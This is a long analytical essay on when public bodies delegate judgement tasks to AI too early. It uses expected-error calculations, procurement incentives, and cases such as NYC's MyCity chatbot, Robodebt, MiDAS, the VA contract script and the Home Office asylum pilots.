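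Fast progress also makes other evidence out of date, including the supplier's demonstration and a neighbouring school's good experience last spring, so it is a reason to test quickly and often. A university could keep 200 essays that two lecturers have marked independently and run each new model on them in an afternoon. Stephen Aguilar, a University of Southern California researcher who used to develop educational technology, told The Markup that different versions of a model can give different results, so evaluation has to be continuous.

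Fast progress in AI can be a reason to wait. If next year's tool will be far better, a school that waits gives up only a year's use of a mediocre tool and avoids the trouble of installing it. A school could instead adopt now and upgrade later, which works if its contract lets it switch tools and it tests each upgrade.

### What waiting costs

To illustrate the two harms that the last premise compares, suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims a month and its staff get 100 wrong. A new tool is either good, with 50 wrong decisions a month, or bad, with 200. The agency thinks there is a 75% chance that the tool is good, and finding out would take six months.

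A good tool prevents 50 errors a month and a bad one adds 100. If the chance that a tool is good is 75%, each month of untested use changes the number of errors by an average of 0.75 × (−50) + 0.25 × 100 = −12.5. The table shows the expected change over three years, compared with leaving the work to staff.

| Policy | First 6 months | Next 30 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never check | −75 | −375 | −450 |
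| Test for six months, adopt only if good | 0 | −1,125 | −1,125 |
| Adopt now, measure, drop after six months if bad | −75 | −1,125 | −1,200 |

The best policy in the table starts at once, so the official who wants to adopt early is right about that. But starting at once prevents only 75 more errors than testing first, while measuring the tool prevents 750 more than never checking it.

The advantage of starting early is also fragile. If the chance that the tool is good falls below two in three, early use adds errors on average. Early use also does net harm if each error a bad tool adds is twice as harmful as each error a good tool prevents. In that case, the harm over the first six months is equivalent to 75 extra errors. This could easily happen if the bad tool stops people's income and the good one mainly catches small overpayments.

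A limited trial avoids most of this risk. If the agency uses the tool on one claim in ten, it sees 600 decisions in six months, more than enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 20% one. A bad tool then adds 60 wrong decisions before the agency drops it, instead of the 600 it would have added if used on every claim. However, a good tool helps fewer people during those six months.

Delay sometimes does much more harm than in this example. If the present system leaves people without care or income for months, even a mediocre tool may be an improvement, and six months is a long time to wait for a test. An agency in that position has good reason to start a trial immediately and keep it short. Schools are rarely in that position. Aguilar advised school districts to slow down, "because there's no rush", and to let suppliers prove that their products are worth the money.

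### Los Angeles and Ed

The Los Angeles district shelved Ed in June 2024, after three months. The chatbot had cost nearly $3 million, and AllHere, the start-up that made it, had already laid off more than half its staff. A district spokesperson refused to say how well Ed had worked or how many students and parents had used it. If the district learned anything from using Ed early, it did not share it with other schools.

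AllHere's founder was later indicted for fraud. On 25 February 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters, and two days later the school board voted unanimously to put him on paid leave. The authorities have not explained the investigation, but AP's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reports that it appears to relate to the AllHere contract. Carvalho resigned in June 2026. His letter mentioned neither the search nor the chatbot, and MyNewsLA's *Alberto Carvalho Resigns as LAUSD Superintendent Amidst Investigation* (2026) quotes his wish for schools to focus on learning "without distraction". He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, according to KOGO's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026). An indictment is only an accusation, and neither it nor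 the search shows how well Ed worked.

It is also unclear how much judgement Ed exercised. Carvalho promised that it would personalise each student's education. Looking up a grade or a bus time for a parent is clerical. Recommending extra help for a struggling reader takes judgement, and a parent who simply follows the recommendation has delegated that judgement. But the reports on Ed describe a conversational assistant and do not suggest that it graded students or assigned them to classes. Ed is therefore a good example of an early-adopter story but a weak one of premature delegation. Its most visible failure was the supplier's collapse, which a review of the company's accounts might have predicted but a test of the chatbot's answers would not.

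A school district can hand a judgement task such as grading to AI without a grand launch or any early-adopter story. San Diego's schools bought the tool that suggested grades to Roberts and her colleagues as part of a broader contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The school board approved the contract without discussion, alongside more than 70 other items, and two board members later said they hadn't known it involved AI.

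### New York and MyCity

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a more direct test of the argument, because the mayor used part of that argument to defend the chatbot. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about regulations, as part of an AI plan that the city presented as the first for a major American city. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the tool, said that the question in every conversation with the city's small-business commissioner was "How do we get to yes?" In a recording quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), he said they should work through concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down".

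In 2024 journalists from The Markup and The City tested the bot and found that it gave unlawful advice. It told employers that they could take their workers' tips. It also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams replied that with any technology "you need to put it out into the real environment".

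Adams had a point, since real users ask questions that no tester thinks of. But the question about tips has a known answer set by a fixed rule, and journalists found the error simply by asking. City lawyers could have put a few hundred such questions to the bot before the launch and checked the replies in a few days. The launch was premature given what the city could reasonably have found out, even though answering such questions is closer to clerical work than to judgement.

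Testing the chatbot in real use was also a poor way to discover this error. In The Hill piece *Our government shouldn’t use the public sector as a guinea pig*, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society points out that the city learns of wage theft mainly when workers complain. A worker is less likely to complain if the employer can cite the city's chatbot. The people who bore the risk of the experiment had not agreed to take part, and the city had no reliable way to hear from them.

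Public use did not fix the chatbot's faults either. Adams predicted that improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business*. About two years after the launch, the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. It also concluded that the city had poorly managed the whole MyCity project, on which it had spent $100 million.

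In January 2026, his first month as mayor, Zohran Mamdani called New York City's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it. Building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported on 30 January that the city had no date yet for taking it down, but VICE describes it as already gone.

New York City still uses AI. In *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, McDonough (2026) describes a mayor under pressure both to use more of it and to restrict it. The city's oversight of AI has improved slowly. McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that a state audit in August 2026 found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI.

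### What the argument supports

Poor human decisions and the need for practical experience are good reasons to run a limited trial, but not to adopt a tool without one, because they apply equally to good tools and bad ones. Rapid progress in AI is a reason to start the trial soon, keep it short and repeat it when the model changes. It is also a reason not to hand over decisions permanently after a single test.

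Full delegation is justified only if the two remaining premises hold for the institution itself. The tool must make better decisions than the present staff on the institution's own cases, in the way it will be used there, and delay must do more harm than the tool's errors. If both are true, keeping the work with people hurts the public, and the institution should hand the task over. To find out, it has to measure its own error rate and the tool's, and a limited trial is usually the quickest way to do that.

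## Procurement incentives

A procurement incentive is a feature of prices, contracts, budgets or buying rules that rewards acquiring a system whether or not there is evidence that it works. Public bodies also often buy in ways that leave no room for a limited trial. A finance officer who spends a grant before it lapses and a head teacher who accepts a free trial may both be acting sensibly and honestly, yet their school can still end up with a marking tool that nobody has tested.

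### The sales pitch

The supplier of an AI tool usually knows far more about its performance than the buyer does. Suppose a supplier tries its marking tool in twenty schools and it works well in four. The sales team can truthfully describe those four, and a buyer who hears only about them cannot tell this tool from one that worked in all twenty. In States Newsroom's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026), Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, says there is "always an asymmetry" between what providers know and what school districts know.

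The asymmetry also discourages suppliers from testing their products further. If buyers can't recognise a well-tested tool, they won't pay extra for it, and a company that commissions an independent study has higher costs and no more sales. Binkley (2023), in *Educators alarmed by flood of $190 billion in federal spending*, reports that researchers at Harvard and at universities in Norway and Germany reached a similar conclusion about education technology. Kia McDaniel, a curriculum director in Maryland, told him that her team looked for products backed by independent research. Many products had none, so the team often relied on results from the supplier's own staff.

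The Gates Foundation's *Buying blind*, an outline for a research project, says that school districts buy AI tools on the basis of demonstrations, peer recommendations, cost and brand, and seldom on independent evidence of student outcomes. The project starts from this assumption and has not yet shown it to be true.

According to States Newsroom, suppliers to school districts in most cases have to sign a data agreement, complete a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews. Allentown, Pennsylvania, has a two-phase review that bars suppliers from selling student data or training models on it. These checks protect pupils, but a tool could pass all of them and still mark essays badly. Allentown's superintendent, Carol Birks, says that the whole burden of these decisions falls on individual districts and that state guidance would help. States may not have much guidance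 to offer yet. Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) notes that formal research on effectiveness is slow, few independent sources evaluate AI tools, and state agencies typically lack the technical capacity to examine suppliers' claims in depth.

### Nearly free offers

Public bodies tend to examine expensive purchases most closely, so a very cheap tool can avoid much of the usual review. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with employees of seven US cities. A purchase that began with a full public request for bids went through six common steps. Several of these steps were skipped for AI that cost less than a set threshold, which staff could buy with a purchasing card, and for AI bought through "piggyback" contracts, which let a city buy on terms another public body has already agreed. Five of the seven cities could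 not build AI themselves, so they depended on suppliers.

A price threshold for procurement review can miss serious risks, because even a free tool can do thousands of dollars' worth of harm to each family it wrongly flags for fraud. Such a threshold makes sense for printer paper, since a city that buys bad paper loses little more than the price.

The largest experiment with low prices is OneGov, a programme through which the US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies. GSA (2025) announced on 6 August that OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise would be available for $1 per agency. It announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude six days later, and $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini on 21 August.

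Agencies took up the offers quickly. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* quotes a GSA director who said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Fewer people may use them, as OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local government.

When an agency buys a licence for a general chatbot, its employees decide whether to use it for judgement tasks. Most use is probably drafting, searching and summarising. But if a caseworker pastes in a disability claim and asks whether it looks genuine, she is using the chatbot for a judgement that nobody considered when the agency bought it.

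### AI inside an existing contract

San Diego's school board approved a grading tool in 2023 without knowing it used AI. The tool, Writable, uses an OpenAI model to suggest grades and give feedback on students' writing. Writable and the district declined to tell reporters what it cost, but Voice of San Diego (2024) found the contract in board documents. The district had agreed to pay the publisher Houghton Mifflin about $83,000 to put its high school English curriculum on the publisher's online platform, run dozens of training sessions over three years, and provide Writable. The documents named Writable once and never mentioned AI.

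The contract was on the superintendent's consent agenda, a list of items that a board approves in a single vote. This one had more than 70 items and passed unanimously. Shana Hazan, the board's president, said she read every item on every consent agenda but hadn't realised that Writable used AI. Richard Barrera, another member, was not confident that he would have voted for it, at least without discussion and community input.

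Jen Roberts, the San Diego teacher who said the tool saved her time, learned to use it at a training session that summer. In NSPR's *California teachers are using AI to grade papers. Who’s grading the AI?* (2024), she calls it "very accurate" for average students but says it sometimes graded strong students too low and struggling students too high. Corsi and colleagues later found the same pattern in university marking. Roberts routinely checked the grades but only spot-checked the feedback, so some students received comments that no teacher had read. She said that faster feedback let her assign more writing, and that her students were improving sooner than the previous year's had. One teacher's comparison of two classes can't establish that the tool caused the improvement.

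Whether this delegation was premature depends on how much the grades counted. Alex Kotran, who runs an education non-profit that Google and OpenAI support, told NSPR in 2024 that he knew of no systematic study of how well AI graded English papers. San Diego's teachers had started using the tool when there was little evidence that it graded well, and the board had no AI policy. Limited evidence may be enough for practice essays that a teacher checks, but not for grades that go on a transcript.

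Reading contracts more carefully would solve only part of the problem. When reporters asked for a list of the AI products in use, the district couldn't produce one. It told Voice of San Diego that at least eight of its programs had AI features, but that until the past year these features either hadn't existed or hadn't been marketed as AI. A board can therefore approve a reading program that has no AI and find a year later that an update has added AI grading. Alix Gallagher, an education policy specialist at Stanford, told The Markup that other boards had very probably made the same discovery as San Diego's, and that staff would need to ask about software updates as well as new purchases. That would be a lot of work, because districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, according to a report by the software company Instructure cited by States Newsroom.

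The San Diego district promised to tell board members more about the contracts it put before them and set up a task force to write an AI policy. By May 2026 Roberts was using another tool, a chatbot that asks students questions as they read, according to KPBS's *How a San Diego English teacher is using AI in her classroom* (2026). By then, nearly 1,200 people had signed a parents' petition for less screen time and limits on students' use of generative AI.

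### Money with a deadline

Temporary funding can make an untested purchase look sensible. Suppose a school district has $100,000 and is considering a tool that costs that much. The tool has a 30% chance of bringing benefits worth $200,000, and otherwise it will bring none. A proper test would take a year. The table shows the district's average gain or loss if it can keep unspent money and if the money lapses in June.

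| | Money the district can keep | Money that lapses in June |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now, untested | −$40,000 | +$60,000 |
| Test for a year, buy only if it works | +$30,000 | $0 |

With ordinary money, the district should test first. With money that is about to lapse, it should buy at once, since a tool that will probably fail is still better than nothing. The district is reasoning correctly in both cases, and the deadline alone reverses the answer. (A grant that allowed districts to reserve money for a purchase until a test had finished would remove the problem.)

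Congress gave US schools $190 billion in pandemic aid and didn't require them to report individual purchases publicly. A school business manager in rural Wisconsin told Binkley, who was reporting for the Associated Press, that suppliers' calls were "like a vampire smelling blood". Binkley asked the 30 largest districts for their technology contracts, and about half provided records. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had signed contracts worth at least $70 million with 12 companies and consultants over two years. It paid $2 million for a mathematics app that fewer than half of its elementary pupils used, for less than five minutes at a time on average. Louisville's district had signed contracts worth more than $30 million, and when Binkley asked for its evaluations of them, it said it had none.

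This spending is only indirect evidence about AI. Most of the products taught pupils or kept schools in touch with parents, and an unused app wastes money but makes no decisions. Districts were also buying in an emergency, so the deadline was not their only reason to hurry. But temporary money should affect testing in the same way whatever the product is. States Newsroom reports that districts began to look harder at what they were buying as the aid ran out and budgets shrank.

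### Paying for licences or for results

Schools usually pay for software per user or per school. Magic School AI, for example, cost $100 per teacher per year in Los Angeles in 2024. Under these contracts, the supplier earns the same whether the tool's output is right or wrong, and whether or not anyone uses it. Binkley cites a 2019 study by an education technology company that found schools left 67% of their software licences unused.

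The newer OneGov agreements charge for use instead. Agencies no longer pay for idle licences, but the supplier earns more when staff use the tool more, including for work it does badly. OpenAI's agreement requires it to give GSA data on use and cost savings, with a checkpoint after a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's terms. Neither kind of data would show how many claims an agency had wrongly refused with the tool's help.

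An outcomes-based contract ties part of the payment to results. Suppose a school could pay $100 for each pupil who uses a reading tool, or $40 for each user plus $100 for each one who reaches an agreed standard. A supplier that expects 60% of pupils to reach the standard would expect to earn $100 per pupil under either contract. A supplier that expects only 20% to reach it would expect $60 per pupil under the second contract, and may well turn it down. The second contract gets suppliers to act on what they know about their own products, which the buyer could not otherwise learn.

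Bellwether recommends that states consider such contracts. They require both sides to define success in advance, and they can require separate results for groups such as pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. But the guide gives no figures on how well these contracts have worked, and they are hard to design. If half the pupils in a school would reach the standard without any tool, the supplier of a useless one still collects $90 per pupil. To avoid this, the school needs a comparison group. Effective contracts also set conditions for how schools use the product, which is fair to the supplier but gives it an excuse when results are poor.

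Judgement tasks are a further difficulty because the obvious measures of success reward the wrong things. A school that pays according to how often teachers accept the suggested marks rewards automation bias. If a benefits agency pays for each suspected fraud, its supplier profits from suspecting more people. A better contract for the school would pay according to how closely the suggested marks agree with those of two independent markers on essays the supplier has never seen, and would repeat the check whenever the model changed. Even then, the payment comes after the decisions, and withholding a supplier's fee doesn't help a family that has already lost its income. For high-stakes decisions, an outcomes-based contract can therefore supplement a test before use but can't replace one.

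### Renewal

The first OneGov offers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, warned that the nominal prices made the deals sound "exciting and low risk", but that the real costs would come later, once staff had built their work around the tools. She predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal.

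The price list on GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI) shows the three offers as of late November 2026. Suppliers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.

| Product | Price in August 2025 | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
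| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

So far, Tillipman's warning looks partly right. GSA still obtained large discounts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase. OpenAI also dropped a fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google has extended its original price twice. But an agency that paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT now pays for every use, which it may struggle to budget for. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that such costs are hard to predict because suppliers don't clearly explain how they count and bill tokens.

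The experience of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how hard it can be for an agency to stop using an AI product. HHS launched Claude across the department in December 2025, as FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* describes, a couple of months after giving its staff ChatGPT. Early in 2026 President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and HHS cut off access to Claude. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, said the decision could wipe out 18 months of work. A court blocked the government's measures in March, and the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products in April.

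In October HHS announced that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition, so that the department could keep its existing Claude service until it could hold a wider competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, lists those needs, which include chat, drafting and summarising, but several of Anthropic's competitors sell tools for all of them. Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. The $1 offer can't have caused all of that dependence, because the FDA employee's 18 months of work began well before the offer. Switching was also possible, since the FDA began moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini during the ban.

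Switching costs make it harder for an agency to drop a tool that proves unreliable. In the earlier example, the agency with 1,000 claims a month did best by adopting at once, measuring, and dropping the tool after six months if it proved bad. That result assumed that the agency would drop it. If staff have come to depend on a bad tool and the agency keeps it for the remaining 30 months, the tool adds 3,000 wrong decisions. Adopting at once led to only 75 fewer errors on average than testing first, and there was a one-in-four chance that the tool was bad. So if the agency is more than 10% likely to keep a bad tool, it should test first.

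### When a cheap pilot teaches the buyer something

GSA has a good reply to much of this. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said in GSA's announcement of the new OpenAI agreement that it had started the cheap offers so that other agencies could try AI before committing to a long acquisition. A long acquisition is also a poor test of a tool, because it mostly compares suppliers' written promises, and the model may have changed by the time the agency signs. An agency can learn much more by using the tool in its real work for a month, at a price of one dollar.

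But the agency learns this only if it measures the tool's errors while it can still readily stop using it. GSA itself advises agencies to start with a small group of users and measure the results before buying on a large scale. Launching the tool across a whole department leaves no one to compare the users with and makes everyone dependent on it at once. The agency should also know the renewal price before it starts. In August 2026, a month before the first offers were due to end, FedScoop found that the suppliers had published few details of what would follow.

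Sumner County, Tennessee, came closer to following GSA's advice. Its middle-school reading scores had stopped improving, and it wanted to know whether AI could give pupils immediate feedback and show teachers where those pupils were struggling. The district tried a tool called Coursemojo in one sixth-grade classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, leaving the other half for comparison. It has kept the tool, though States Newsroom doesn't report how the two halves performed. Small pilots can also expose faults that wouldn't appear in a supplier's demonstration. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told States Newsroom about a middle school where a teacher piloting an AI tool noticed that it misread or unfairly penalised pupils who were still learning English.

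Chicago's school district had planned to give high school students Google's Gemini chatbot in the 2026–27 school year. Eng (2026), in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*, reports that teachers learned in August that the district had dropped the plan. Officials said they had made the decision in May, after the district's AI committees questioned whether it was ready and teachers in three schools had tried the chatbot. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a non-profit, began campaigning against the roll-out only in August, too late to have influenced a decision made in May, though it suggested that it had played a part. Eng gives no results from the three schools, so the chatbot may have performed badly there, or the trial may just have shown how much preparation the other schools would need. The district may still introduce Gemini at individual schools that want it.

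## Savings targets and automated decisions in public agencies

An agency finds it much harder to drop an unreliable tool if the government has already spent the savings. This suggests that agencies delegate judgement tasks too early because someone has promised savings or they have too few staff, and software seems the only way to cope. This is a simpler explanation than status or imitation.

### Savings booked in advance

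Suppose a benefits agency expects new software to recover $100 million a year in overpayments, but a test shows that 40% of the debts it identifies don't exist. If nobody has relied on the estimate, the agency lowers it to $60 million and works on the errors. But if the treasury has already put the $100 million in the budget and promised it to hospitals, the same finding leaves the budget $40 million a year short, and a minister has to cut something else or explain the shortfall.

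Once the saving is in the budget, officials also have less to gain from testing the system, because a good result only confirms the budgeted figure and a bad one makes trouble for whoever ordered the test. If the saving comes from job cuts, the staff who could do the work by hand may have left by the time anyone finds the errors.

The software's errors can also be hard to see in the agency's accounts. When someone pays a debt she doesn't owe, the agency records the money as a saving, just as it would for a real debt. More mistakes by the software can therefore increase the total recovered.

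Treasuries have good reason to ask for an estimate of savings before they fund a project, since an agency could otherwise promise anything. But it is dangerous to spend the projected savings before anyone has tested the tool.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a budget measure from the start. The Minister for Social Services proposed it in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, it began as a pilot and grew in later budgets.

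The scheme relied on income averaging. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, and she gets a bill for $2,600 that she doesn't owe. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, notes in The Conversation that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

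That calculation is clerical, and a computer performs it without error. Deciding whether a mismatch means that the person owes money takes judgement. Staff used to investigate mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt removed that step and left people to prove that they owed nothing.

The Robodebt scheme already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. An ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017, and in 2018 the head of the department asked its chief lawyer about the scheme's lawfulness (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). The government continued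 the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. In 2020, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement.

Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, was struck by how far public servants would go to oblige ministers on "a quest for savings". Her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Officials may have avoided asking whether the debts were real because the savings were already counted in the budget, but that doesn't excuse the concealment.

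### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency was under pressure to catch more fraud. In 2011 the state's auditor estimated that missed fraud and other mistakes had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud.

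Lawsuits later described how MiDAS worked. It looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could treat the discrepancy as fraud. Until August 2015, it made that judgement without human involvement. The penalty was four times the sum in question, and the state collected it by taking wages and tax refunds.

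MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that period. The state then reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). That figure covers cases that the computer had decided, and other reviews found lower rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported in May that the agency had reversed the fraud finding in 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, from a batch of about 28,000. By August the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%.

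Records obtained later show that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they restored human checks, Government Technology reports. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports another warning sign: the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. But the agency's notices were so poor in 2014 that many people could not appeal in time. The 62,000 cases in the large review all involved people who had not appealed, and about 44,000 of those findings were wrong. An agency that counted unchallenged decisions as correct would have missed these errors.

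The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). It kept MiDAS but required a person to verify each finding of fraud. The agency remained under pressure to collect money. In January 2017, weeks after the 93% figure became public, the Associated Press (2017) reported that auditors were again urging it to pursue employers who hadn't paid what they owed.

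### What carries over to language models

Neither system used a language model, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model would be wrong. A current model could detect from the student's payslips that she earned nothing while she was studying. Such a check might have prevented many of Robodebt's false debts.

The institutional problems carry over much more fully. Staff can investigate only so many people in a week, but an agency using software can accuse thousands at almost no extra cost. Each accused person has to spend time disproving the claim, and the agency's accounts don't show that time. A better model makes fewer mistakes per thousand cases, but an agency that trusts it may run it on many more people.

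A language model's errors are in one way harder to challenge than those of averaging. Simple arithmetic could show what was wrong with averaging, and a tribunal that rejected it in one case had found a fault that affected everyone. A language model assesses each file separately, so a mistake in one case may reveal little about the next. To show that the model is unreliable, an outsider needs many cases and the right answer to each.

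### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no background in government or health care. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write a script, finishing the first version the next day, according to ProPublica (2025), which obtained the code.

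The script gave older OpenAI models roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked them to label it "munchable" unless it directly supported patient care. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts and valued more than 1,000 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A companion article by ProPublica found that the script had marked an internet service contract as one the VA could cancel.

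A model from late 2026 would read the whole contract and probably get the price right. But the contract wouldn't show whether a hospital could manage without the service, because that depends on the hospital's staff and equipment. Someone would have to supply those facts, and the 30-day limit left little time to collect them.

Lavingia described no test of the script's accuracy before he used it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He passed the list to VA employees, and the VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it. If those reviews took place, the script only made recommendations. But staff told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions and that DOGE had sometimes given them only hours to defend a contract. One email, written before the script existed,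 limited the defence to 255 characters. If the same limits applied to the script's list, its label was closer to a default decision, which would stand unless staff could quickly justify keeping the contract. Veterans who relied on the services had no way to object.

The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, while Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655, according to ProPublica. At least two dozen of the cancelled contracts had been on the script's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This overlap doesn't show that the script caused those cancellations, and the VA's lists were too incomplete to establish whether it did.

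The savings from cancelled contracts are also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined DOGE's work at another department, Homeland Security. FedScoop (2026) reports that the department partly ended a contract after committing nearly $167 million to it, then spent more than $48 million on continuing work. If an agency counts the value of a cancelled contract as a saving but still needs the work, it will have to correct the figure.

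### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

The UK Home Office had a backlog of asylum cases and a large bill for housing people waiting for decisions. It tested two AI tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool searched government guidance on claimants' home countries and saved caseworkers an average of 37 minutes per case. The other summarised asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more.

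Caseworkers who had the summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Sampled decisions from the two groups were of similar quality.

However, specialists had checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and they removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on quality therefore covers only the summaries that passed, and the pilot cannot show what caseworkers would have done with the others. If the Home Office drops the check, about one summary in eleven will be faulty, at the pilot's error rate. If it keeps the check, it has to pay for the specialists' time. Averaged over all cases, including those whose summaries were removed, the tool saves about 21 minutes per case, so a check longer than that takes more time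 than the tool saves. The evaluation doesn't report how long the checks took.

Newer models would probably make fewer errors than the one in the pilot. Caseworkers' own notes may also leave things out, and without a human baseline nobody can say whether 9% is worse. The caseworkers interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but the shoppers in the experiment described earlier also underestimated how much AI summaries had influenced them.

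Claimants have little chance to correct a summary. According to a legal opinion reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office doesn't show them the tools' output or tell them it is using AI. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, but she won't know whether the summary left out part of her story.

The government published the evaluation and announced plans to expand AI in asylum work on the same day, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full roll-out and monitoring the tools closely afterwards. In spring 2026, *Asylum*, a Home Office written answer to Parliament, stated that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use. The department had a backlog to clear but still tested the tool before expanding it.

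### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, has traditionally let doctors provide most treatments without prior approval. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. For certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors there must now either get approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI.

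CMS wants to cut waste, which by one estimate makes up 25% of US health spending. It pays each company a share of the spending that the company's refusals avoid. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and CMS audits the decisions and reduces payment for inaccurate or late ones. A company also loses its payment for any refusal overturned by a resubmission or an appeal.

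According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has refused the claim. If a patient goes without treatment after a wrong refusal, there is nothing to appeal, and the company keeps its payment unless the doctor resubmits successfully or an audit finds the mistake.

CMS had good evidence that requiring approval can save money safely. It had earlier tested the requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys in a few states, and extended the scheme nationwide after an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. However, that scheme did not depend on AI or pay reviewers a share of the savings.

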